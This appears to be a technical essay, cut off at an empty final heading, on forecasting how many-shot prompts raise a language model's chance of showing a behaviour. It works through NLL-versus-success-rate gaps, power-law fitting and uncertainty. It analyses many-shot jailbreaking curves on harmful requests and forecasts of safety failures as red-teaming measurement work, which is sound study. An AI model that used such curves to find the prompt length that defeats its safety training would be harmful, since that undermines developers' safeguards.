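Let S be the probability that a response shows the behaviour in any wording. If the chosen answer shows it too, then

NLL = −ln S + W

where W is minus the log of the probability of those exact words, given that the response shows the behaviour. Only S matters for the success rate.

When the answer is a one-word label, W is zero and S is e^(−NLL), but when the answer runs to several paragraphs, W makes up nearly all of the NLL. Suppose such an answer has an NLL of 500 nats (the unit of NLL) and S is 0.1%, so −ln S is 6.9 and W is 493.1. If more shots bring the NLL down to 400, the answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely, but its probability is still negligible. S may have risen to 50%, with W at 399.3, or stayed at 0.1%, with W at 393.1. An NLL of 400 is therefore consistent with a judge counting half of the responses or only one in a thousand.

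The NLLs that Anil and colleagues plotted for forbidden requests lie in this range. Raising S from one in a million to certainty lowers the NLL by only 13.8 nats, so most of a 100-nat fall probably comes from the model picking up how the answers in the prompt are written, such as their length, layout and tone. The yes/no personality questions don't have this problem, so their curves are better evidence of the success rate.

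### The same average with different success rates

Even with one-word answers, the mean NLL doesn't fix the success rate. The table shows three invented sets of questions.

| Set | NLL of each question | Mean NLL | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 for all | 0.69 | 50% |
| B | 0.01 for 90% of them, 6.84 for the rest | 0.69 | 89% |
| C | 0.10 for 90% of them, 3.00 for the rest | 0.39 | 82% |

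Sets A and B have the same mean NLL, but the model succeeds far more often on B. If more shots turned B into C, the mean NLL would fall by almost half, and the success rate would fall too. The chance of success on the hard questions would rise from 0.1% to 5%, which lowers their NLL a lot but adds few successes. On the easy questions it would fall from 99% to 90%, which hardly affects the mean NLL but lowers the success rate.

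For one-word answers, the success rate is still at least e^(−mean NLL), which is 50% for sets A and B.

The floor K is ambiguous for the same reason. A floor of 0.1 may mean that the model never gets past 90% on any question, or that one question in 70 has an NLL that stays at 7, perhaps because somebody mislabelled it. In the second case, the success rate would level off near 99%.

Ackerman and Panickssery divided the NLL by the number of tokens, which makes long and short answers comparable but can hide a single decisive token. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme case for copying strings of 0s and 1s. If a transformer of a common type can copy every opening stretch of some endless string with complete certainty, it will copy some other long strings wrongly, even though its average NLL per token on them approaches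 zero as they get longer. The team also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on strings of 0s and on the same strings with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the two average NLLs drew closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The measurements were noisy, but the trend matched the proof.

### Loss and success on reasoning tasks

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared NLL with success on harmless tasks. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's long-context model, up to 500 worked solutions and measured both how often its final answers were correct and the NLL of one reference solution to each test problem. The tests were MATH (high-school competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (simpler arithmetic word problems). For GSM8K, the examples in the prompt came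 from MATH.

| Test | Shots | Success rate as shots increase | NLL of the reference solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 4 to 500 | peaks at about 125 shots, then falls | no matching rise |
| GPQA, 198 questions | 5 to 250 | rises up to 125 shots, lower at 250 | no matching rise |
| GSM8K, 500 problems | 4 to 500 | keeps improving | almost no change |

A forecast from the NLL curve would have missed the decline on MATH and the improvement on GSM8K. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that NLL is not a reliable proxy for performance on problem-solving tasks, because a problem has many correct solutions and NLL scores only one of them.

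They also tried prompts whose example solutions came from the model itself rather than people. On MATH, these prompts raised the success rate by about 5% over prompts with human-written solutions, but the human-written solutions gave a lower NLL. This fits the split into S and W. If the reference solution is in a human style, human-written examples make its wording more likely, whether or not they help the model solve the problem.

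Another of their experiments supports this. They took MATH solutions that the model had written after prompts of various lengths, then measured the NLL of those solutions after other prompts. The NLL was generally lowest when the two prompts had similar numbers of shots. Solutions written after 4 shots became less likely as the prompt used for scoring got longer. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar curves, and the gap between them showed no consistent pattern. So the NLL mostly depended on whether a solution resembled what the model would write at that prompt length.

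The GPQA result is the weakest of the three, because the test is small and its scores vary a lot between runs. All the NLL measurements come from one early version of one model, on tasks whose answers include a chain of reasoning. They don't show that NLL misleads on yes/no questions, where W is zero.

Studies of longer contexts have found the same gap. They mostly report perplexity, which is e raised to the average NLL per token. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested a method for extending a model's context window on an arithmetic task. The method cut perplexity at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to 15.4, but the model still rarely gave the exact answer. Perplexity on the answer's digits alone was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give.

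*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which models' perplexity on long texts failed to match their performance on long-context tasks, but also newer work that found a link between the two. One group found a significant correlation among versions of a single base model that differed in how their context windows had been extended. Another found a link after improving the metric. These results support using NLL to rank models, which requires only that a lower NLL goes with a higher success rate. Forecasting a success rate also requires knowing which rate corresponds to a particular NLL, such as 300.

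### Fitting the success rate directly

A researcher who wants to forecast a success rate can fit that instead. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) does this for models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompts. It takes the belief-dynamics formula that Bigelow and colleagues use for log-odds and adds a starting rate and a ceiling:

success rate = p₀ + (q − p₀)/(1 + e^(−b−γ·n^(1−α)))

Here p₀ is the starting rate, q is the ceiling and n is either the context length or the number of shots. The rate is halfway between p₀ and q when n is (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

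With this formula, a smooth increase in log-odds can produce an abrupt change in the success rate. The table uses p₀ = 0, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5. The constant b is −6 for the curve with a 100% ceiling and ≈ −5.46 for the other.

| Shots | Success rate, ceiling 100% | Success rate, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 50% | 38% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 60% |

The two curves are practically identical up to 16 shots, so a direct fit needs measurements from the steep part of the curve and beyond. NLL is still useful because it can show change while successes are too rare to count. One could measure both NLL and the success rate at moderate lengths and fit a curve that converts one into the other. That conversion would have to hold at longer lengths, and on MATH it did not, since the success rate fell beyond 125 shots without a rise in NLL.

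### How averaging can produce a power law

Averaging can also create the power law. The clearest demonstration involves repeated attempts at the same problem with the same prompt. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows.

Yet Brown and colleagues (2024) found that minus the log of the average success rate falls as a power law in k. Once failures are rare, this quantity almost equals the average failure rate. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed that data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. They looked at 128 MATH problems and the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The curve for each individual problem fell exponentially, as expected, but the average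 over problems followed a power law, with exponents from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest.

This happens because some problems are far harder than others. If the problems' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Failure rate, p = 50% | Failure rate, p = 10% | Failure rate, p = 1% | Average over all problems |
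|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 39% | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | about 10^(−30) | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |
| 999 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The failure rate in each single-problem column eventually drops close to zero, but the average falls only tenfold each time the number of attempts grows about tenfold. The problems that account for most of the failures change as attempts increase. After 99 attempts they are mainly those with p around 1% or less, and after 999 attempts mainly those with p around 0.1% or less.

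Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), with constant of proportionality A, then for large k

−ln(average success rate) ≈ A·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a fixed number for any given b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law with exponent b requires that density near zero. The reason is that the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. A density proportional to p^(b−1) makes the share of problems below any small value x proportional to x^b, so the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relation.

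In the even spread, b is 1. With an exponent of 0.37, there are many more very hard problems. For every 100 problems with p below 1 in 1,000, about 43 have p below 1 in 10,000.

The power law depends entirely on these problems. If we drop the hardest tenth from the even spread, so that p runs from 10% to 100%, the average failure rate after 99 attempts is about 1 in 3.4 million instead of 1 in 100, and then falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks tend to have a suitable spread because their designers avoid problems that are all too easy or all too hard. They add that researchers may pay more attention to results that show a power law.

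One can therefore forecast the average from how difficulty varies across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the problems' success rates on single attempts and calculated the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the average. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) improves the method by fitting the distribution directly to each problem's counts of successes and attempts.

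### Does the same happen with shots?

The theorem doesn't apply directly to shot-count curves. Independent attempts leave p unchanged, so the chance that all of them fail must fall exponentially on each problem. But adding shots changes how the model behaves on the next question, and the shape of that change can't be derived from arithmetic alone.

However, the Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues gives a curve whose gap to its floor eventually shrinks exponentially. Suppose each question's NLL follows C·e^(−rn) + K, where n is the number of shots and the rate r differs between questions. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, the average is

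NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues tried. The constant α is the shape parameter of the gamma distribution, and n_c is the inverse of its scale parameter, so the average rate is α/n_c. α is small when many questions have very low rates. This derivation gives a possible theoretical justification for the formula, which previously lacked one, and it doesn't require any individual question to follow a power law.

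If this account is right, the exponent depends on both the model and the question set, so replacing a few slow questions could change it even if the model learns in the same way. A small exponent could also mean that the behaviour is already common on most questions while a few resistant ones keep the average NLL high. In that case, a developer who interpreted the small exponent as general resistance would be wrong about most of the questions.

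To test this, a researcher could plot a separate curve for each final question, averaging its NLL over many draws of examples at each number of shots and subtracting the curve's floor. If averaging over questions creates the power law, the individual curves should bend downwards on log-log axes while the overall average stays straight. If each question follows a power law with a similar exponent, the individual curves should be straight too.

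No published study appears to have done this. Anil and colleagues plotted averages over questions. Bigelow and colleagues cite those curves to justify assuming a power law in their model of how a single belief changes, but a law that holds for the average need not hold for any one question. The closest test is *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025), which splits the curves by the order of the examples, adding them one at a time, up to 20, in many random orders. On average, most of the improvement came within the first 8 examples, and performance then levelled off. Individual orders did not show the plateaus that earlier studies had reported at 4 and 8 examples. An average over prompts can therefore have a shape that the individual curves lack, but the study doesn't show whether the same is true of averages over questions.

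### When the hardest question takes over

A power law that comes from averaging over questions eventually breaks down on a real test set, because the number of questions is limited. For repeated attempts, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows that the average over a limited set of questions is a finite sum of exponentials. The apparent power law therefore ends once the hardest question dominates the sum.

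To see how sudden this can be, take 100 problems with p spaced evenly from 0.5% to 99.5%.

| Attempts | Average failure rate, unlimited problems | Average failure rate, 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.96% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | 0.00004% |

Nobody could tell from the averages up to 99 attempts that the set of problems was limited. The power law overestimates the failure rate by a factor of 15 at 999 attempts and by a factor of more than 1,000 at 1,999. By then, the hardest problem accounts for almost all the remaining failures.

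A shot-count curve would break in the same way if its power law came from questions with different exponential rates. The curve could look straight over the measured range and then steepen in a longer context, even though the model was using the examples just as before. Measuring many more questions, including some harder ones, would move the break to a higher number of shots. If one of the questions never improves, the curve levels off instead, because that question's NLL keeps the average up however many shots the prompt contains.

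## How precisely do a few shot counts fix the curve?

Even if the power law with a floor is the right formula, a researcher has to estimate three constants from perhaps seven or eight points, and an error in the exponent can hide an error in the floor. The table compares the floorless curve from the first section, 4n^(−0.5), with a curve that has a floor of 0.1 and a slightly larger exponent. The floorless curve reaches an NLL of 0.05 at 6,400 shots.

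| Shots | 4n^(−0.5) | 3.9n^(−0.548) + 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.77 | −2.2% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.92 | −3.8% |
| 8 | 1.41 | 1.35 | −4.7% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −4.6% |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.68 | −3.3% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.1% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.29 | +15% |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.187 | +50% |
| 6,400 | 0.050 | 0.132 | +164% |

The two curves are less than 5% apart at every power of two from 1 to 64 shots, but the second never falls to 0.05. On log-log axes, the second curve's slope is −0.53 at one shot, because its exponent is larger, and −0.44 at 64 shots, because its floor has begun to flatten it. Its average slope is close to −0.5, the constant slope of the first curve.

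If we also raise the whole second curve by 2.4%, the largest gap up to 64 shots shrinks to 2.4%. Telling the curves apart then requires average NLLs accurate to about 2%. If the NLL's standard deviation across questions equals its mean, this accuracy requires about 2,500 independent questions at each shot count. With 256 questions, the standard error is about 6%.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the floor. If we knew that the floor was zero and that each of the seven points up to 64 shots had an independent error of about 5%, a straight line through the points on log-log axes would forecast 6,400 shots, with a 95% range of roughly 4,400 to 9,200. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that an error in one measurement affects such a forecast more when the measurement or the forecast is farther from the centre of the data. Here, a 5% error at 64 shots changes the predicted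 NLL at 6,400 shots by about 6%, while the same error at 8 shots changes it by less than 1%.

An unknown floor adds uncertainty that this calculation leaves out. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that errors in the floor are correlated with errors in the other two constants. The error band it plots for a forecast applies only if the floor is known.

Measuring at higher shot counts helps, because at 256 shots the two curves in the table are 15% apart, which a moderately careful experiment would detect. But from 1 to 256 shots, the curve 3.96n^(−0.53) + 0.04 stays within about 5% of the curve with no floor. It reaches an NLL of 0.05 only at about 80,000 shots, which at 15 tokens per shot is more than a million-token window can hold.

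### Equally good fits to training data

AI developers use the same kind of formula to forecast how a model's loss, its average NLL per token on ordinary text, will fall with more training compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined how much these forecasts depend on which of several good fits a researcher happens to find.

They started from the most common fitting procedure, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla. The formula is

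loss = E + A₁·N^(−α₁) + A₂·D^(−α₂)

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data and E is the floor. A program looks for the five constants that minimise the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It scores these differences with the Huber function, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few outliers can't dominate. The search works by making small improvements to a starting guess, and it can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. The program therefore repeats it from thousands of starting guesses and keeps the best result.

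Mlodozeniec and Frei applied this procedure to four sets of 81 to 149 real training runs each: the Chinchilla runs, Meta's runs for Llama 3, and two newer collections from Apple and the open Delphi project. For each set, they then searched for the constants that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data, while still fitting at least as well as the standard result. Depending on the set, one extreme fit implied 14 to 146 times as much compute as the other for the same loss.

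These extremes come from a local search that may have missed more extreme values, so the true ranges could be wider. But some of the spread comes from imperfect fitting. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value, so many other fits are just as good. A procedure that got closer to the lowest error would exclude some of them.

Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed an artificial example to show that the problem can persist even when the fitting is nearly perfect. They generated ten points with 2% noise, spread over four powers of ten in compute, from two power laws with different exponents joined in the middle. They chose this data because several single curves would fit it well. When they fitted the one-variable formula, loss = E + A·x^(−α), two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum implied amounts of compute that differed 74.6-fold. The example shows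 that such ambiguity is possible, but not how common it is.

All of these are training curves, not shot-count curves. But the one-variable formula has the same form as the shot-count power law, with n in place of x, C in place of A and K in place of E. In both cases, a steeper curve with a higher floor can look like a shallower one with a lower floor. The factors of 14 to 146 don't carry over to shot counts, partly because fitting the real datasets required five constants instead of three. Measuring another shot count also takes far less compute than training another model, so a researcher can reduce the noise more easily. However, shot-count curves usually cover a narrower range. For example, 1 to 256 shots is only 2.4 powers of ten.

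### A guaranteed range of predictions

Mlodozeniec and Frei compute the range of predictions from all fits that are nearly as good as the best, instead of reporting one fit. They can prove that their method has missed none of these fits.

The power law can be written as K + C·r^(ln n), where n is the number of shots and r is e^(−α). Increasing K, C or r raises the prediction at every shot count above one and never lowers it at one shot. A "box" of possible constants might have K from 0 to 0.1, C from 3 to 4 and α from 0.5 to 0.6. At 16 shots, the lowest prediction in this box is 0.57 and the highest is 1.10, so if the measured NLL is 1.50, every curve in the box misses it by at least 0.40. Adding up these minimum misses over all the measurements gives a lower bound on the fitting error of every curve in the box. If that bound is too high, the program can discard the box without checking individual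 curves. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

To find the upper limit of the forecast at, say, 6,400 shots, the program always works on the remaining box with the highest possible prediction at that shot count. It stops when every curve in that box fits within the chosen tolerance, and the box's highest prediction becomes the upper limit. A similar search gives the lower limit. Any curve of this form that fits within the tolerance and has constants in the searched ranges must then predict a value between these limits.

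In the artificial example, the certified range for the loss at 300 times the largest measured compute was 0.12 to 0.24, and each end took less than a minute to compute. The method was too slow for the five-constant formula at the required tolerance, so the results on real data rely on a local search. The shot-count formula has only three constants, so the method would run quickly on it.

The range is not a confidence interval. Mlodozeniec and Frei treat the measurements as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the fit would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new noise. A tolerance of 1% is also very strict. When someone fits three constants to ten noisy points by least squares, the expected squared error of the true curve is 10/7 that of the best fit, or 43% higher. A range that admits only fits within 1% of the best can easily exclude the true curve. The range also assumes that the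 formula itself is correct.

A twofold range in the loss corresponded to a 75-fold range in compute because the curves were nearly flat by then. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) found the same effect with shots. It estimates how many examples a written task description is worth by finding where the curve measured without the description reaches the error achieved with it. Switching between four ways of drawing the curve between measurements changed no model's median estimate by more than 1.4 examples. Although the estimates stayed within the measured range, the differences were larger at high shot counts, where a small change in error corresponds to many more examples.

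### Choices the researcher makes

Fitted constants also depend on decisions that many papers don't report. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on how models improve with scale. Of these, 45 gave a numerical law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 provided analysis code. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four.

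Li and colleagues then refitted three collections of training runs, changing one decision at a time:

- **Starting values.** On a reconstruction of the Chinchilla data, starting from the published constants gave almost exactly the published law, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. On their own models, the full search gave the law that differed most from the published one.
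- **Measure of error.** Switching between squared, absolute and Huber errors changed the results less than many other decisions did, but the recommended model sizes still covered a wide range.
- **Choice of points.** Removing models with more than about 100 million weights caused a major shift in the predicted best ratio of training data to model size. When they kept only runs below a ratio of 18, the fit placed the best ratio for large budgets below 18. When they kept only runs above 22, it placed it above 22.

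They also advise against the common shortcut of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, because this exaggerates errors at small values. An error of 0.01 is 0.5% of an NLL of 2 but 50% of an NLL of 0.02. Taking logarithms gives each point the right weight if errors are proportional to the NLL, but gives points at high shot counts too much influence on the exponent if errors have about the same absolute size everywhere. Fitting a straight line also assumes that the floor is zero without testing this.

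More data doesn't always pin down a curve's constants. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) had 100 training configurations for a formula with seven constants, and still warns that different combinations of constants can match the data about equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested 24 published experiments for a related problem, in which model size and training data rise together so closely that a fit can't separate their effects, and 13 failed. Similarly, in most shot-count experiments each additional shot also makes the prompt longer, so the curve alone can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of a longer text.

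### Measurements that share a prompt

The usual formulas for the error of a fitted line assume that each point's error is independent. This is often false for shot counts, because the points at 64, 128 and 256 may all come from single passes over the same prompts. If a prompt happens to begin with unusually helpful examples, all the later points will be too low together. Arora and colleagues also used single passes in their experiments on artificial data, scoring each test document at every example it contained.

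Suppose 25 prompts each produce a smooth curve, but the exponent varies between prompts, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Only the 25 prompts are independent, so the standard error of the mean exponent is about 0.1/√25, or 0.02, however many shot counts are measured on each prompt. A standard fitting program will report a much smaller error if it is given 256 points from the average curve, because they lie close to a line. For the curve that reaches its target at 6,400 shots, raising or lowering the exponent by 0.02 changes the forecast to 4,600 or 9,200.

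Using the same questions at every shot count also has an advantage. An unusually hard set may raise the whole curve by a constant factor, which changes the intercept but not the exponent. An error formula that ignores the shared questions can give estimates that are too small or too large.

A related problem arises when many questions share a few sets of examples, because adding questions does not average out the peculiarities of those sets. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used ten fixed sets at each shot count and reported how much accuracy varied between them, which is more informative than an error bar based only on the number of questions.

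### Where does the straight part begin?

Anil and colleagues did not give a rule for where the straight part begins, so a researcher who picks the starting point after seeing the plot can choose between very different forecasts.

Suppose the true NLL after n shots is 4/(1 + n/8), a bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and no floor. It reaches 0.05 at 632 shots. We measure it without noise at powers of two up to 64 shots and fit a straight line on log-log axes three times, each time starting from a different shot count.

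| Points used | Fitted exponent | R² | Forecast for an NLL of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 shots | 0.50 | 0.94 | about 8,400 shots |
| 8 to 64 shots | 0.72 | 0.993 | about 1,400 shots |
| 16 to 64 shots | 0.79 | 0.998 | about 1,000 shots |

R² is the share of the variation in log NLL that the line accounts for, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit. All three values are high, but the forecasts are too high by factors of 1.6 to 13. Dropping early points improves the forecast in this example, but it could make the forecast worse if the true curve had a floor, because a floor flattens the curve most at the later points.

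A high R² rules out very little, because almost any steadily falling curve produces one. A straight line fitted to the first seven points of 3.9n^(−0.548) + 0.1 has an R² of 0.9993, even though that curve never falls below 0.1. Other measures of fit have the same weakness. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to complete curves of probability against shots, using small models trained on artificial data. All four formulas had an average NRMSE (the typical error divided by the average measured value) between 2.68% and 2.79%.

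The pattern of the misses is more useful than their overall size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether they look like noise. In the first row of the table, the points at 1 and 64 shots are both 22% below the line, and the point at 8 shots is 24% above it. This arch is a clear sign that the line has the wrong shape, even though its R² is 0.94.

### How to report the uncertainty

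The simplest way to account for shared prompts is to resample whole prompts. If an experiment has 200 prompts, a program draws 200 of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps all its measurements. The program averages them, refits the curve, makes a forecast and repeats this at least a thousand times. The spread of the forecasts reflects the differences between prompts, including errors that affect a whole curve. If many prompts contain the same final questions or examples, the program has to resample those as groups too.

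*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) did this for training by resampling whole runs and refitting 1,500 times. It also plotted the fitted constants against each other. The same kind of plot for shot counts would show whether fits with higher exponents also tend to have higher floors.

Some versions of this method are unsuitable when the points share prompts. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) keeps the fitted curve, randomly flips the sign of each point's residual, and refits, up to 4,000 times. That is reasonable when every point comes from a separate training run. But if 25 shared prompts have tilted the whole shot-count curve, the fitted curve tilts with it and the residuals stay small, so flipping their signs would reveal almost nothing about the tilt.

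The fitting program must also run every refit to completion. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found implausibly narrow error ranges in the original Chinchilla analysis and traced them to a fitting program that stopped too early.

A researcher can set a rule for the fitting range before looking at the results, or show the results for every reasonable range. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes the second approach with training data. It fits the first five points, then the first six, and so on, and gives a 95% interval for the exponent each time. With shot counts, a researcher would also drop points from the beginning. If the exponent keeps rising, as in the table above, the data have not yet reached a straight section.

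Resampling can't reveal that the formula is wrong, since every refit uses the same one. It is therefore worth fitting several rival formulas too and reporting the forecasts of all that fit acceptably. With the power law alone, a researcher can also set the floor to a series of values, refit the other two constants each time and keep every acceptable result. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the spread of refits understates the likely error in predicting a new measurement. It bases the width of its forecast ranges on the errors made in forecasting larger runs left out of the fit.

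Which quantity the range describes also matters. For the two curves at the start of this section, the number of shots needed to reach an NLL of 0.05 is either 6,400 or infinite, so averaging them makes no sense. Their NLL forecasts at 1,000 shots are 0.13 and 0.19, which for a single-word answer correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 83%. That is precise enough for many decisions. A developer who needs to know how long a prompt can safely be should use the lowest shot count among the acceptable forecasts, because a higher one would leave out some of the risk.

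## How well do the fits predict shot counts left out of the fit?

Few researchers have hidden the later points of a shot-count curve and tried to predict them from the earlier ones. Arora and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using small transformers they trained on artificial data.

### Small models and artificial sequences

The data came from five hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Each has its own probabilities for the moves and the symbols. The transformers learned to predict the next symbol in documents from all five sources. In the test prompts, each shot was a sequence of 3, 5, 8 or 10 symbols, and all the shots in a prompt came from the same source. Arora and colleagues measured the probability the transformer gave to the last symbol of each shot. This probability tends to rise over the prompt as the shots make their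 source easier to identify.

They fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on every curve and scored it on the other 95%. The context window of 1,024 tokens holds about 90 shots of 10 symbols or 250 shots of 3 symbols, so the fits used roughly the first 5 to 13 shots. The forecasts extended to 20 times as many shots as the fits used, the same factor as going from 50,000 tokens to a million.

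The scores are NRMSEs calculated on probabilities. If the average probability is 60%, an NRMSE of 0.05 means a typical error of 3 percentage points.

| Formula | Constants for all five sources | NRMSE when fitted to the whole curve | NRMSE when predicting the last 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.114 |
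| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.182 |

How closely a formula fitted the whole curve did not indicate how well it forecast. Of the four main formulas, the Bayesian one fitted slightly worse than the other three but forecast best. The bounded power law's forecast error was more than twice the Bayesian formula's.

The untied Bayesian formula has a separate constant for the probability of each source's symbols under each of the other sources, while the main version forces many of these constants to be equal. The untied formula fitted the whole curves well but gave the worst forecasts, because many combinations of its constants can match the first few shots and then diverge.

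How the constants were tied mattered almost as much as the choice of formula. Arora and colleagues also tried a different tying that left the same number of constants and fitted the whole curves equally well, but its forecast error was 0.060, barely better than the power law's. The Bayesian formula may also have benefited from sharing constants between sources. The power law had three separate constants for each source, which is a lot to estimate from 5 to 13 noisy points. A power law with one exponent for all five sources would have been a fairer comparison.

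The Bayesian formula's lead disappeared when the fits used a little more of each curve. This table shows the average forecast error for the five models that learned from the shots. These models had 3 to 16 layers.

| Share of points fitted | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
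| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

At 10%, the power law was slightly ahead, and from 20% on, the choice of formula hardly mattered. Fitting more points didn't always help. For the eight-layer model, going from 5% to 10% raised the Bayesian formula's error from 0.042 to 0.052. A second set of models, all trained for the same number of steps, gave the same ranking at 5%, with errors from 0.047 for the Bayesian formula to 0.157 for the bounded power law.

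An error of 0.05 is hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as predicting that the probability will stay at its last fitted value. This baseline is hard to beat on a curve that levels off early. In the earlier hotel example with two rival tasks, the probability of the correct label is 89.9% after five shots and never goes above 90%, so a forecast of no further change would have an NRMSE below 0.002. Arora and colleagues compare the formulas only with one another, so their scores don't show how much any formula improves on this baseline. Scoring the formulas on probabilities also hides errors near the top of the curve.

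### Seven real models, but no forecasts

For real language models, Arora and colleagues report how closely each formula fits the complete curve, but they don't score any forecasts in the main text or the appendix. The seven models are from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families and have 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The test data were two sets of reasoning questions, three sets of yes/no personality questions and one set of harmful requests. The prompts filled context windows of 4,000 to 8,192 tokens, but the fits left out the last 10% because many models did worse there.

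The average NRMSE was 0.160 for the logistic formula, 0.163 for the Bayesian one, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic formula's small lead over the Bayesian one was.

These averages combine tasks with very different errors. On the harmful requests, the NRMSE averaged 0.62 to 0.66, depending on the formula, compared with about 0.07 on the other five test sets. For Gemma 2B, the typical error on harmful requests was larger than the average probability. So none of the formulas closely described the behaviour that matters most for safety, even when the fit used the whole curve. This doesn't prove that the formulas have the wrong shape, because dividing by a low average probability inflates the NRMSE.

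Arora and colleagues write that the Bayesian approach seems better at extrapolating from a few shots, and suggest using it to predict safety failures in advance. Their only forecasts supporting this are for the small artificial models. They did not test forecasts for the versions of those models that they had fine-tuned to suppress a behaviour, which are the closest match to a model with safety training.

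### Held-out steering strengths

Bigelow and colleagues report much higher scores for their belief-dynamics formula. On five sets of personality questions, its predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities measured on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also predicted the crossover point, the number of shots at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

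However, the held-out data were steering strengths and not longer prompts. With steering included, the formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·n^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering and a is a fitted constant. The team measured the behaviour at 33 strengths and 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128. They split the strengths into ten groups and predicted each group using constants fitted to the others, so every fit had already used measurements at up to 128 shots. Most of the strengths were also only 0.1 apart, so a held-out strength usually had close neighbours in the fitted data. The results are good evidence that steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength. They say little about what happens at 500 shots.

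Correlation is also a lenient measure, because it would be 1 even if every predicted crossover were twice the true one. The crossover is sensitive to small errors in the constants. Without steering, it occurs at (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) shots, so a 10% error in b changes it by about 21% when α is 0.5 and by about 61% when α is 0.8.

The correlations for the behaviour were just as high on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 on Gemma 2 9B. The correlation for the crossover was lower on Qwen, at 0.91. The correlation for the behaviour was 0.96 on a task with swapped sentiment labels and 0.87 on traits that the model already tended to show. Bigelow and colleagues add that the formula fits averages better than the raw data.

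The same measurements could be used for a real forecast test. One could fit the formula to the 17 of 25 shot counts that are 32 or lower, then predict the results at 40 to 128 shots.

### Held-out prompt lengths

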